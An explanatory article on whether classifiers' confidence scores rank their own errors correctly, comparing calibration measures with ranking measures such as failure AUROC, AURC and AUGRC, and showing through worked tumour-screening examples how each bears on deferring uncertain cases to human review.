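# Does a Model's Stated Uncertainty Rank Its Errors Correctly? Confidence Outputs and Ranking Losses for High-Stakes Binary Decisions

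## What does it mean for a model's uncertainty to order its errors?

A binary classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of two classes, such as tumour or no tumour, or fraudulent or honest payment. Many are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and most can estimate the probability that each decision is correct. The classifier can then decide the cases where this probability is high and leave the rest to a person. This works only if most of the mistakes it would make are among the cases it leaves to a person.

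Suppose a network is given a scan and outputs a tumour probability of 0.8. Its *decision* is the more probable class, "tumour", and the decision is an *error* if the patient has none. Missing a tumour is also an error, and usually a worse one, but the standard definitions count both alike. *Confidence* is a score that is higher when the model rates its decision as more likely to be correct, and *uncertainty* is the same scale reversed. Because confidence refers to the decision rather than the tumour, a network that gives a tumour a probability of 0.03 decides "no tumour" with a confidence of 0.97.

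The hospital then picks a *threshold*, τ. It accepts decisions whose confidence reaches τ. Below τ it withholds the network's decision and passes the scan to a radiologist or a backup system, which is *deferral*. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the arrangement as a pair of functions, a classifier *h* and a confidence score *g*:

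$$(h,g)(x)=\begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{defer} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule uses g(x) only to compare it with τ. As the hospital lowers τ, cases pass the threshold from most to least confident, so g(x) affects the outcome only through how it ranks the cases.

Confidence can come from three places. The simplest is the class probability itself. For a binary task in which the network gives the first class a probability *p*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, use the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which runs from 0.5 to 1. A designer can also add a *confidence head*, an extra output or small network trained to predict whether the main decision is right. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, criticize this design because the head produces its number independently of the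 class probabilities, so the quality of that number depends entirely on how well the head predicts. A language model can also give *verbalized confidence*, a number it writes out with its answer. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, collected such numbers from 15 frontier models by prompting alone, which works even when the developer doesn't release the model's internal probabilities.

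### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence. A finite test set cannot settle the matter directly, because hardly any two cases share exactly the same confidence, so the usual measure puts similar ones together. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts *n* test decisions into *M* bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

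$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of decisions in bin *m*, acc is the share that are right, and conf is their mean confidence. Suppose 200 decisions fall evenly into two bins. In the first, mean confidence is 0.95 and 90 of the 100 decisions are right; in the second, mean confidence is 0.65 and 65 are right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0, so the ECE is 0.025.

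*Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) sets out an older version for two-class problems. It compares the predicted probability of the positive class with the share of positives in each bin, and it can disagree with the version above. For example, a network might make 100 "tumour" decisions and 100 "no tumour" decisions, all with a confidence of 0.8, and get 90 of the first group and 70 of the second right. That is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so the confidence looks perfectly calibrated. But 30 of the 100 patients given the all-clear have a tumour, where the stated probability implies 20. The older version gives an error of 0.1.

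The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

The score for stating confidence *c* is (c − z)², where *z* is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 when the decision is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *a*, the expected score is a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c². Its derivative is 2(c − a), so a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating the true chance, c = a. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. ffrench-Constant and colleagues graded their 15 language models with this score, and several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

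A standard decomposition writes the Brier score as reliability, minus resolution, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. Reliability is the squared calibration gap. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy, so it is higher when confidence separates good decisions from bad ones.

### Error ordering

*Error ordering* is how consistently a model gives its wrong decisions lower confidence than its right ones. When test cases are sorted from lowest to highest confidence, a perfect ordering puts every error before every correct decision. Error ordering depends only on how the confidences compare with one another, so halving or squaring all of them doesn't change it.

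Mucsányi and colleagues state a slightly different ideal, that a decision with a higher true probability of being right should have higher confidence. A network can meet this condition and still have errors among its most confident decisions, because some scans are ambiguous to anyone. If each of 1,000 decisions has a true 95% chance of being right, about 50 will be wrong, and nothing in the scans shows which ones. Rabanser and Papernot attribute such losses to "Bayes noise" and distinguish them from ranking error, which a better score could remove. Since nobody observes the true probabilities, researchers test confidence against whether each decision was right. A common measure is the failure AUROC, the chance that a random correct decision has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

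### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical classifiers show that a model can have good calibration or good ordering without the other. Each classifies 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. Classifier A assigns a confidence of 0.90 to every decision, which matches its accuracy but doesn't distinguish its errors from its correct decisions. Classifier B assigns 0.52 to its correct decisions and 0.51 to its errors, so it ranks them perfectly even though it is poorly calibrated.

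| | A: always 0.90 | B: 0.52 if right, 0.51 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.381 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.233 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors left after deferring 100 scans | about 90 | 0 |

All of A's decisions fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.90. B's decisions also fall in one bin, but their mean confidence is 0.519 and their accuracy is 0.90. No threshold separates A's errors from its correct decisions, so a hospital that can do 100 second readings has to choose the scans at random and will catch about ten errors. With B, it can set the threshold at 0.515 and catch every error. Yet A scores better on both ECE and the Brier score. B has the highest resolution that its accuracy allows, 0.09, but its poor reliability outweighs that gain.

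B's defect is also much easier to repair. Anyone with enough labelled scans could replace 0.52 with 1 and 0.51 with 0, and B would be perfect in both respects. No such replacement helps A, because it gives the same number to its errors and its successes.

B is unrealistic in one way. If a group of binary decisions is known to be always wrong, reversing them makes them all correct, so no radiologist needs to review them. In practice, the most uncertain decisions are usually a mixture in which errors are common but still a minority, so someone has to review them.

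A's trick is well known. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a developer who knows only the overall accuracy can bring ECE to zero and could win a benchmark that way. Moon and colleagues note that on a dataset with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC beside ECE and the Brier score for this reason.

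Some real systems resemble A. *Isotonic calibration* fits a never-decreasing curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applied it to the verbalized confidence of four language models and reduced ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032, which is very good. But the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.53 and 0.60, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

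*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) reports the other kind of mismatch. A network for reading handwritten digits erred on 1.69% of test images, and the average probability it gave its predicted class on those errors was 86%. One of those probabilities, seen alone, could mislead a person into trusting a wrong answer, although the high average doesn't by itself prove poor calibration (A's errors all carry 0.90). The probabilities were still useful for comparing cases, with a failure AUROC of 0.97. The ordering was weaker on a binary task, sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The classifier was wrong on 11.9% of reviews, with an average confidence of 74% on those errors and an AUROC of 0.82.

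Signals with the same calibration can also differ in how well they separate correct answers from errors. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbalized confidence with a signal from inside the model and a measure of consensus in its behaviour. Their ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043 were statistically indistinguishable, but the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution of verbalized confidence. The ECE comparison is rough because each signal's pooled figure covers a different set of questions.

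### Which property does a user need?

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that a confidence score used only to select or filter cases needs to order them correctly but doesn't need to be calibrated. For example, a hospital can use a validation set (labelled scans kept out of training) to find a threshold that defers only 20% of scans, or one that leaves at most 5% errors among the accepted decisions. It then applies that threshold to new patients, and it makes no difference whether the value is 0.93 or 0.515.

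Guo and colleagues had argued for calibration using much the same situation, in which a diagnosis network hands over to doctors when its confidence is low. Jaeger and colleagues have the stronger argument, but only where there are labelled cases that resemble the future ones, because their procedure relies on them. A hospital without such cases has to choose its threshold from what the confidence score is supposed to mean, and then calibration matters a good deal.

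Calibration also matters when the confidence is used as a probability. A doctor may weigh "0.8" against a patient's other test results, or a program may combine it with probabilities from another sensor. A rule may compare the expected cost of an error with the cost of a second reading. B's 0.52 would be misleading in all three cases, even though B's queue is in perfect order. A's 0.90 is a fair summary of A's overall record but gives no information about the individual patient.

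Even a well-calibrated model can rank its errors so poorly that avoiding them means withholding many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the user must also discard 52% of the correct ones. Published AUROCs for language models on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, but the share of correct answers discarded falls below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95. A deferral system sends those correct answers to a reviewer instead of discarding them, and each one takes up the reviewer's time.

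Good ordering doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the selection of cases from the question of whether acting on them improves the final decisions. A radiologist who misreads the same ambiguous scans as the network will correct few of its errors, however well the network ranks them.

### Names and origin

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters blurred by worn type and electrical noise. The machines could reject a character instead of guessing, and one of Chow's criteria for an optimum system was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Rejecting a case instead of guessing became known as the *reject option*. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to reject. *Ambiguity rejection*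 applies where the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of cases, for instance because the classes overlap. *Novelty rejection* applies when a case is too unlike anything in the training data.

The direct descendant of Chow's problem is now called *selective classification*. It concerns the trade-off between how many cases a system decides and how often it is wrong on them. *Misclassification detection* and *failure prediction* both refer to the narrower task of telling a classifier's wrong decisions from its right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the standard baseline for that task, which uses the largest output of the softmax as the confidence. The softmax is the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities adding up to one. Jaeger and colleagues found that by 2022 the research had split into largely separate fields with their own test protocols, and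 that methods with strong technical similarities had never been compared with each other.

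## How is the ordering of errors measured?

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 scans and gets 900 right, and the hospital sets its threshold at a confidence of 0.9. Every decision is then either confident or unconfident, and either right or wrong:

| | Confident (accepted) | Unconfident (deferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 780 | 120 |
| Wrong | 20 | 80 |

*Coverage* is the share of cases on which the hospital accepts the network's decision, here 800 out of 1,000, or 0.8. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the accepted decisions, here 20 out of 800, or 2.5%. Write c_i for the confidence of decision *i*, and let e_i be 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. At a threshold τ,

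$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau]}$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

*RewardUQ* (2026) uses a table like this for reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. It counts a prediction as confident if the plausible ranges for the two answers' scores don't overlap. It then condenses the table into one number:

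$$RS_\alpha=\frac{CR}{R+\alpha W}-\frac{CW}{W+\alpha R}$$

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CR and CW are how many of each are confident. With α = 0, the score is the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong ones that are. For the scans it is 0.87 − 0.20 = 0.67. This version does not depend on how often the model errs. A model with 100 right predictions (40 confident) and 10 wrong ones (2 confident) scores 0.2, and so does a model with 105 right (42 confident) and 5 wrong (1 confident), which makes half as many errors. *RewardUQ* sets α to 0.2 so that accuracy also counts. For ordinary binary tasks, it also splits the table by true class, which separates confident misses from confident false alarms.

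All of these numbers are calculated at a single threshold, and a different threshold can reverse the ranking of two networks. Researchers who compare methods without a particular hospital in mind prefer measures that cover every threshold.

### Failure AUROC

Failure AUROC is one of these measures. To compute it, a researcher takes every pair made up of one right and one wrong decision and finds the share in which the right one has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half:

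$$\mathrm{AUROC}_f=\frac{1}{RW}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

The name comes from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As the hospital lowers its threshold, it accepts a larger share of the right decisions and a larger share of the errors. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second, and the area under it equals the pair probability. The table above gives one point on the curve, where the hospital accepts 87% of right decisions and 20% of errors.

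Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, define ranking performance for two random decisions with losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂:

$$\Pr[\,c_1<c_2\mid \ell_1>\ell_2\,]$$

With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a right decision, this is the chance that the wrong decision of a pair has the lower confidence. Both inequalities are strict, for different reasons. If the condition allowed equal losses, pairs of two right decisions would count as well. A model could then improve its score by giving its right decisions different confidences, which does nothing to separate them from the errors. If the comparison of confidences allowed equality, a model that gave every decision the same confidence would score a perfect 1. (Galil and colleagues give accuracy × (1 − accuracy) for this case, but that is the chance of drawing such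 a pair in the first place. Once the pair is given, the probability is 1.)

The strict definition gives no credit for a tie, while failure AUROC gives half credit. Classifier A, which assigned 0.90 to everything, therefore scores 0 under the strict definition and 0.5 under failure AUROC. Galil and colleagues assume that ties don't occur, which is reasonable for a softmax output with many decimal places but not for a language model that writes "0.9" after most of its answers.

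What counts as a good AUROC depends on the task. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Galil and colleagues found values between 0.77 and 0.88 for their 523 networks, with a median of 0.85. On CIFAR-10, a simpler set with ten categories, values were between 0.92 and 0.94. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers use Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Converted to AUROC, the human results that Galil and colleagues collected are mostly between 0.6 and 0.75, though they call the comparison somewhat unfair.

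### The other AUROC

In medical testing, AUROC usually means the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher disease score than a random patient without it. This ordinary AUROC differs from failure AUROC, which compares right and wrong decisions instead of true classes. An example with just six patients can show how much the two values can differ.

| Patient has a tumour? | Tumour probability | Decision at a cut of 0.5 | Confidence | Right? |
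|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.58 | Tumour | 0.58 | Yes |
| Yes | 0.55 | Tumour | 0.55 | Yes |
| Yes | 0.20 | No tumour | 0.80 | No |
| Yes | 0.15 | No tumour | 0.85 | No |
| No | 0.10 | No tumour | 0.90 | Yes |
| No | 0.05 | No tumour | 0.95 | Yes |

Every patient with a tumour scores above every patient without one, so the ordinary AUROC is 1.0. Yet the network misses two tumours, and it assigns those misses higher confidence than its two correct detections. Pairing each right decision with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The right decision has the higher confidence in four of them, so the failure AUROC is 0.5. A hospital that deferred the two least confident cases to a radiologist would send both correct detections and leave both misses unreviewed.

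Deferral is the wrong remedy here because moving the hospital's cut from 0.5 to 0.12 would make all six decisions right. An ordinary AUROC of 1.0 means that such a cut exists, while failure AUROC describes the decisions made at the cut in use.

Failure AUROC can also be perfect when ordinary AUROC is not. Suppose a model assigns tumour probabilities of 0.90 and 0.45 to two tumour patients, and 0.55 and 0.10 to two healthy patients. Both errors have a confidence of 0.55 and both correct decisions have 0.90, so failure AUROC is 1. Ordinary AUROC is only 0.75, because the healthy patient at 0.55 ranks above the tumour patient at 0.45.

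Authors don't always make clear which AUROC they are reporting. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses just "AUROC" for the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports an "error AUROC", which treats errors as the class to detect and equals failure AUROC if higher scores mean higher risk.

### The risk-coverage curve

The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves, so it shows what error rate a hospital would get, which failure AUROC does not. Galil and colleagues give the curve for a small network that classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If the network withholds its least confident 20% of decisions, its error rate falls from about 5% on all images to about 0.5% on the rest.

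*AURC*, the area under this curve, averages selective risk over all coverages. Sort the decisions from most to least confident, so that e₍₁₎ belongs to the most confident. Then

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k,\qquad R_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_{(i)}$$

where R_k is the error rate among the *k* most confident decisions. Lower is better.

Suppose that two scorers, P and Q, assign confidences to the same ten decisions, two of which are wrong. Counting from the most confident, P places the errors at positions 1 and 10, and Q places them at positions 5 and 6. The selective risks are:

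| Decisions accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.303 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.149 |

By AURC, Q is about twice as good as P, but both have a failure AUROC of 0.5. Two errors and eight right decisions make 16 pairs of one error and one right decision, and under both P and Q the error has the lower confidence in eight of them. Under P, the error at position 10 has lower confidence than all eight right decisions, and the error at position 1 has higher confidence than all eight. Under Q, each error has lower confidence than four right decisions and higher confidence than the other four.

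A failure AUROC of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that a score carries no information about correctness, although *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), which reports both measures for a chest X-ray classifier, interprets it that way. Random scores give 0.5, but so does P, which is still useful. A hospital that defers only P's least confident decision catches half of the errors, whereas deferring one decision at random would catch a tenth of them on average.

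Ties can also distort AURC. If classifier A's 1,000 decisions all have a confidence of 0.90 and the data file lists the 100 errors last, a program that breaks ties by file order will accept the correct decisions first and give an AURC of 0.005 instead of 0.1. *ShiftGuard* avoids this by using the selective risk expected under a random order within each tied group.

### Why confident errors dominate AURC

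An error at position *t* from the top belongs to every accepted set of at least *t* decisions. In a set of *k* decisions it adds 1/k to the selective risk, so over all coverages it adds 1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N, divided by *N*. Let H_m be the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, with H₀ = 0. Let *r* be the decision's rank in ascending order of confidence, so that r = N for the most confident. AURC then becomes a weighted count of errors:

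$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(H_N-H_{N-r_i}\bigr)\,e_i$$

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) analyse this form in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. They show that the weights average exactly 1, so the expected AURC of a random order equals the error rate. In a very large test set, each decision's weight approaches −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of decisions with the same or lower confidence. This form also makes AURC usable as a training loss.

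In the ten-case example, P's errors have weights of 2.93 and 0.10, and Q's have 0.85 and 0.65. P's more confident error makes up 97% of its AURC. With 1,000 decisions, the most confident has a weight of 7.49, one in the middle has 0.69, and the least confident has 0.001. In a large test set, the most confident tenth of decisions accounts for about a third of the total weight, and the less confident half accounts for about 15%.

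The large weights come from very strict thresholds. If a hospital accepts only one decision and that decision is wrong, the selective risk is 100%. As the hospital accepts more decisions, the same error makes up a smaller share of them.

### Separating the ordering from accuracy

AURC also depends heavily on how often the classifier is right. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that an AURC of 0.05 could come from ideal confidence scores on one classifier and from random ones on another. The random case is a classifier with 5% errors. The ideal case can be worked out from the lowest AURC possible at an error rate ε, which for a large test set is

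$$\mathrm{AURC}^*=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

A network with an error rate ε of 30% that ranks its errors perfectly has an AURC of about 0.05, the same as a network with an error rate of 5% that ranks its errors at random.

*Excess AURC* subtracts this unavoidable part, the best possible AURC (AURC*), from the AURC. With ten decisions and two errors, AURC* is 0.031, so the excess is 0.272 for P and 0.118 for Q. A perfect ordering always has an excess of 0, but accuracy still affects the excess of imperfect orderings. Galil and colleagues compare two models that give every decision the same confidence, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 20%. Neither can rank its errors, but their excess AURCs are 0.178 and 0.318.

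*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* therefore divides the excess by its value for random scores:

$$\mathrm{NAURC}=\frac{\mathrm{AURC}-\mathrm{AURC}^*}{\varepsilon-\mathrm{AURC}^*}$$

A perfect ordering now gives 0 and a random one gives 1, whatever the model's accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same ratio, under the name relative AURC, for programs that identify molecules from mass spectra. The ratio is 1.61 for P and 0.70 for Q, so by this measure P is worse than random and Q is better, although their failure AUROCs are the same.

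### Generalized risk and AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to averaging selective risk in the first place. Selective risk is the chance that a decision is wrong given that the hospital has accepted it. They consider this the right figure for a patient whose result has passed a fixed threshold. To judge a whole system across thresholds, they argue, one should use the chance that any incoming case ends in an error that nobody reviews. They call this the *generalized risk*:

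$$\text{generalized risk}(\tau)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i\,\mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau]$$

Generalized risk divides the number of accepted errors by all cases instead of only the accepted ones. In the table of 1,000 scans, it is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%, compared with a selective risk of 2.5%. *AUGRC*, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, averages generalized risk over all coverages.

P's generalized risk is 0.1 when the hospital accepts between one and nine decisions, and 0.2 when it accepts all ten. Q's is 0 for the first four, 0.1 at five, and 0.2 from six to ten. Both average 0.11. As a weighted count,

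$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{N}\,e_i$$

so the weight of an error rises in a straight line with its rank. P's errors have ascending ranks 10 and 1, and Q's have 6 and 5, which both add up to 11. Among 1,000 decisions, the most confident error counts twice as much as one in the middle, compared with eleven times as much in AURC.

Traub and colleagues also derive an identity that links AUGRC to failure AUROC and accuracy *a*:

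$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

If we draw two decisions at random and use the second's confidence as the threshold, AUGRC is the chance that the first decision is wrong and passes. The first term of the identity covers the cases where the second decision is right, and the second term covers those where both are wrong. For P and Q the formula gives 0.10 instead of 0.11, because it describes the area under a smooth curve, while the example averages over ten steps. The gap is the error rate divided by 2N, so it is negligible in a large test set.

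AUGRC ranges from 0 to 0.5, and random scores give a value equal to half the error rate. Classifiers A and B are each right on 900 of 1,000 scans, but A has an AUGRC of about 0.05 and B has one of about 0.005.

The identity implies that AUGRC and failure AUROC always agree on which of two confidence scores for the same classifier is better. AUGRC adds information only when accuracy differs. For example, a network with 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.80 has an AUGRC of 0.023. A network with 95% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.70 has a lower, and therefore better, AUGRC of 0.016 because it makes fewer errors.

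Judged by failure AUROC alone, a model can appear to improve when it becomes less accurate. Suppose Q's least confident decision, which was right, becomes wrong while all ten confidences stay the same. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but failure AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.71 because the new error has the lowest confidence. AUGRC gets worse, from 0.11 to 0.12, and so does AURC, from 0.149 to 0.159. Galil and colleagues respond to a version of this objection by saying that it requires an artificial model whose predictions change while its confidences don't, and that they saw no such effect among the real networks they tested.

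### Five requirements and a benchmark

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

| Requirement | Meaning | Examples that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Responds to both accuracy and the quality of the ranking | Failure AUROC |
| Monotonicity | Improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays fixed | AURC, excess AURC, failure AUROC, Brier score |
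| Ranking interpretability | Reflects how many swaps separate the ranking from a perfect one | AURC, excess AURC |
| Flexibility in the confidence score | Works with any score, including one from a separate network | Brier score |
| Flexibility in the error | Works with error measures other than right or wrong | Failure AUROC |

They judge that only AUGRC meets all five requirements. The last requirement matters when errors have unequal costs. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and therefore the same AURC, while one makes its costlier errors with greater confidence. Measures based only on whether each prediction is right or wrong cannot distinguish the two systems, and AUGRC can do so only if the user replaces e_i with a cost.

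The second and third requirements partly assume the conclusion. Traub and colleagues measure ranking quality by failure AUROC, which counts all swaps equally, and AURC fails because it doesn't. But AURC is internally consistent. Its weights rise with confidence, so moving any error below a correct decision always lowers it, as does correcting any error. It conflicts with failure AUROC only when one ranking is better in some places and worse in others, as with P and Q, because the two measures weight swaps differently.

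Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure matters in practice by ranking 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. They resampled each test set 500 times to check that the rankings were stable. The two measures gave a different top three on five of the six datasets.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with higher accuracy and higher failure AUROC had the worse AURC. It made 446 errors, but four very confident ones caused the main peaks in its selective risk. The most confident errors were images that were highly ambiguous or had the wrong label. A hypothetical classifier with 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and a perfect ordering has an AURC of 0.005. If someone mislabels its most confident case, so that a right decision counts as an error, AURC rises by 0.0075, which more than doubles it. AUGRC starts at about the same value and rises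 by only 0.001.

AURC and AUGRC may disagree less on binary decisions. The benchmark's only two-class task is detecting tumours in tissue images from the CAMELYON-17 collection, and on its standard test set the two measures rank all 13 scores in the same order. This is weak evidence because several of the scores tie. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), which compares deferral methods for models that match images with text, also reached the same conclusions with both measures.

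### Do confident errors deserve the extra weight?

There is a serious case for AURC's emphasis on confident predictions. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), who use a form of AURC as a training reward in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, call this emphasis sensible. Confident predictions tend to stay in the accepted set as the threshold rises, while unconfident ones drop out early, so almost every threshold will accept a very confident error.

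*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) studies classifiers that separate harmful Android apps from harmless ones. It evaluates their confidence scores by excess AURC and calls confident errors that pass without review "silent failures". One detector was designed on the assumption that its errors would be apps unlike those it was trained on. In the paper's test, the errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical, where confidence was high. A measure that gives little weight to the most confident predictions could miss this pattern. Two detectors with equal failure AUROC can differ in how many of their errors are made with high confidence.

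Rabanser and Papernot also object to failure AUROC from the user's perspective, because a higher failure AUROC doesn't always mean a larger area under the accuracy-coverage curve (one minus AURC). A developer who tunes a model for failure AUROC may therefore get worse accuracy on the accepted cases. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* recommends normalized AURC for the same reason.

But the extra weight suits only some users. Q has the better AURC only because of thresholds at which the hospital accepts four decisions or fewer and sends at least 60% of its cases to a radiologist. If the hospital defers between 10% and 40% of cases, P's selective risk is half of Q's at every step, because P's least confident decision is an error and Q's four least confident decisions are all correct. Averaged over coverages from 60% to 100%, selective risk is 0.149 for P and 0.258 for Q, which reverses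 the AURC ranking. AURC's weighting suits a system that decides alone only on its most confident cases, such as a screening program that clears the safest tenth of scans without a human reader. For a hospital with few radiologists to spare, AURC puts most of the weight on thresholds that the hospital will never use.

If the range of coverages is known in advance, a partial area over that range is a better guide than either full area. Galil and colleagues define one for AURC, and Traub and colleagues suggest one for AUGRC. If the hospital has a maximum error rate instead, the natural measure is the largest coverage that stays within it. Galil and colleagues found two ImageNet networks that this measure ranks in the opposite order from accuracy and AURC. The EfficientNet had better accuracy and AURC, but its accuracy on accepted images did not exceed 95% at any coverage. The vision transformer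 stayed above 95% at every coverage below one half, so a user who needed 95% could have automated nearly half of the cases with it and none with the EfficientNet.

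## Does better calibration improve the ordering of errors?

A developer can improve a classifier's calibration by adjusting its confidences after training to fit held-out labelled cases, or by changing the training itself. In a binary task, the usual adjustment after training doesn't change the order of the errors. Some of the best-known changes to training make the order worse.

### What recalibration does to the order

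Most adjustments work on the *logit*, the raw score that a network converts into a probability. With two classes and a tumour probability *p*, the logit is s = ln(p/(1 − p)). It is positive when the decision is "tumour" and negative when it is "no tumour", and its size |s| increases with confidence.

*Temperature scaling*, the most widely used adjustment, divides every logit by the same positive number T, which the developer fits to the held-out cases. Rabanser and Papernot write out the resulting confidence for two classes:

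$$c_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|s|/T}}$$

With T = 2, confidences of 0.95 and 0.80 become 0.81 and 0.67. For any positive T, a larger |s| still gives a higher confidence, so the cases keep their order. The decisions also stay the same, because dividing by T doesn't change the sign of the logit. ECE may fall a lot, but failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC don't change.

*Platt scaling* replaces the logit with as + b. The positive slope *a* acts like a temperature, but the offset *b* shifts every logit in the same direction. This raises the confidence of one kind of decision, lowers the confidence of the other, and flips decisions that were close to the cut. The effect can be large. In the earlier example of six patients, the network's two misses had higher confidence than its two correct detections. With a = 1 and b = 2, the figures change as follows:

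| Patient has a tumour? | Tumour probability before | Confidence before | Tumour probability after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Yes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Yes | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| No | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

All six decisions are now right, and the two detections that had the lowest confidence now have the highest. Ordinary AUROC is 1.0 before and after the offset, because the offset doesn't change how the patients rank by tumour probability.

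An increasing map of the tumour probability can change how the decisions that stay "tumour" interleave with those that stay "no tumour", but it can't change the order within either group. If a developer applies Platt's formula to the confidence instead, all the decisions form a single list, and their order doesn't change.

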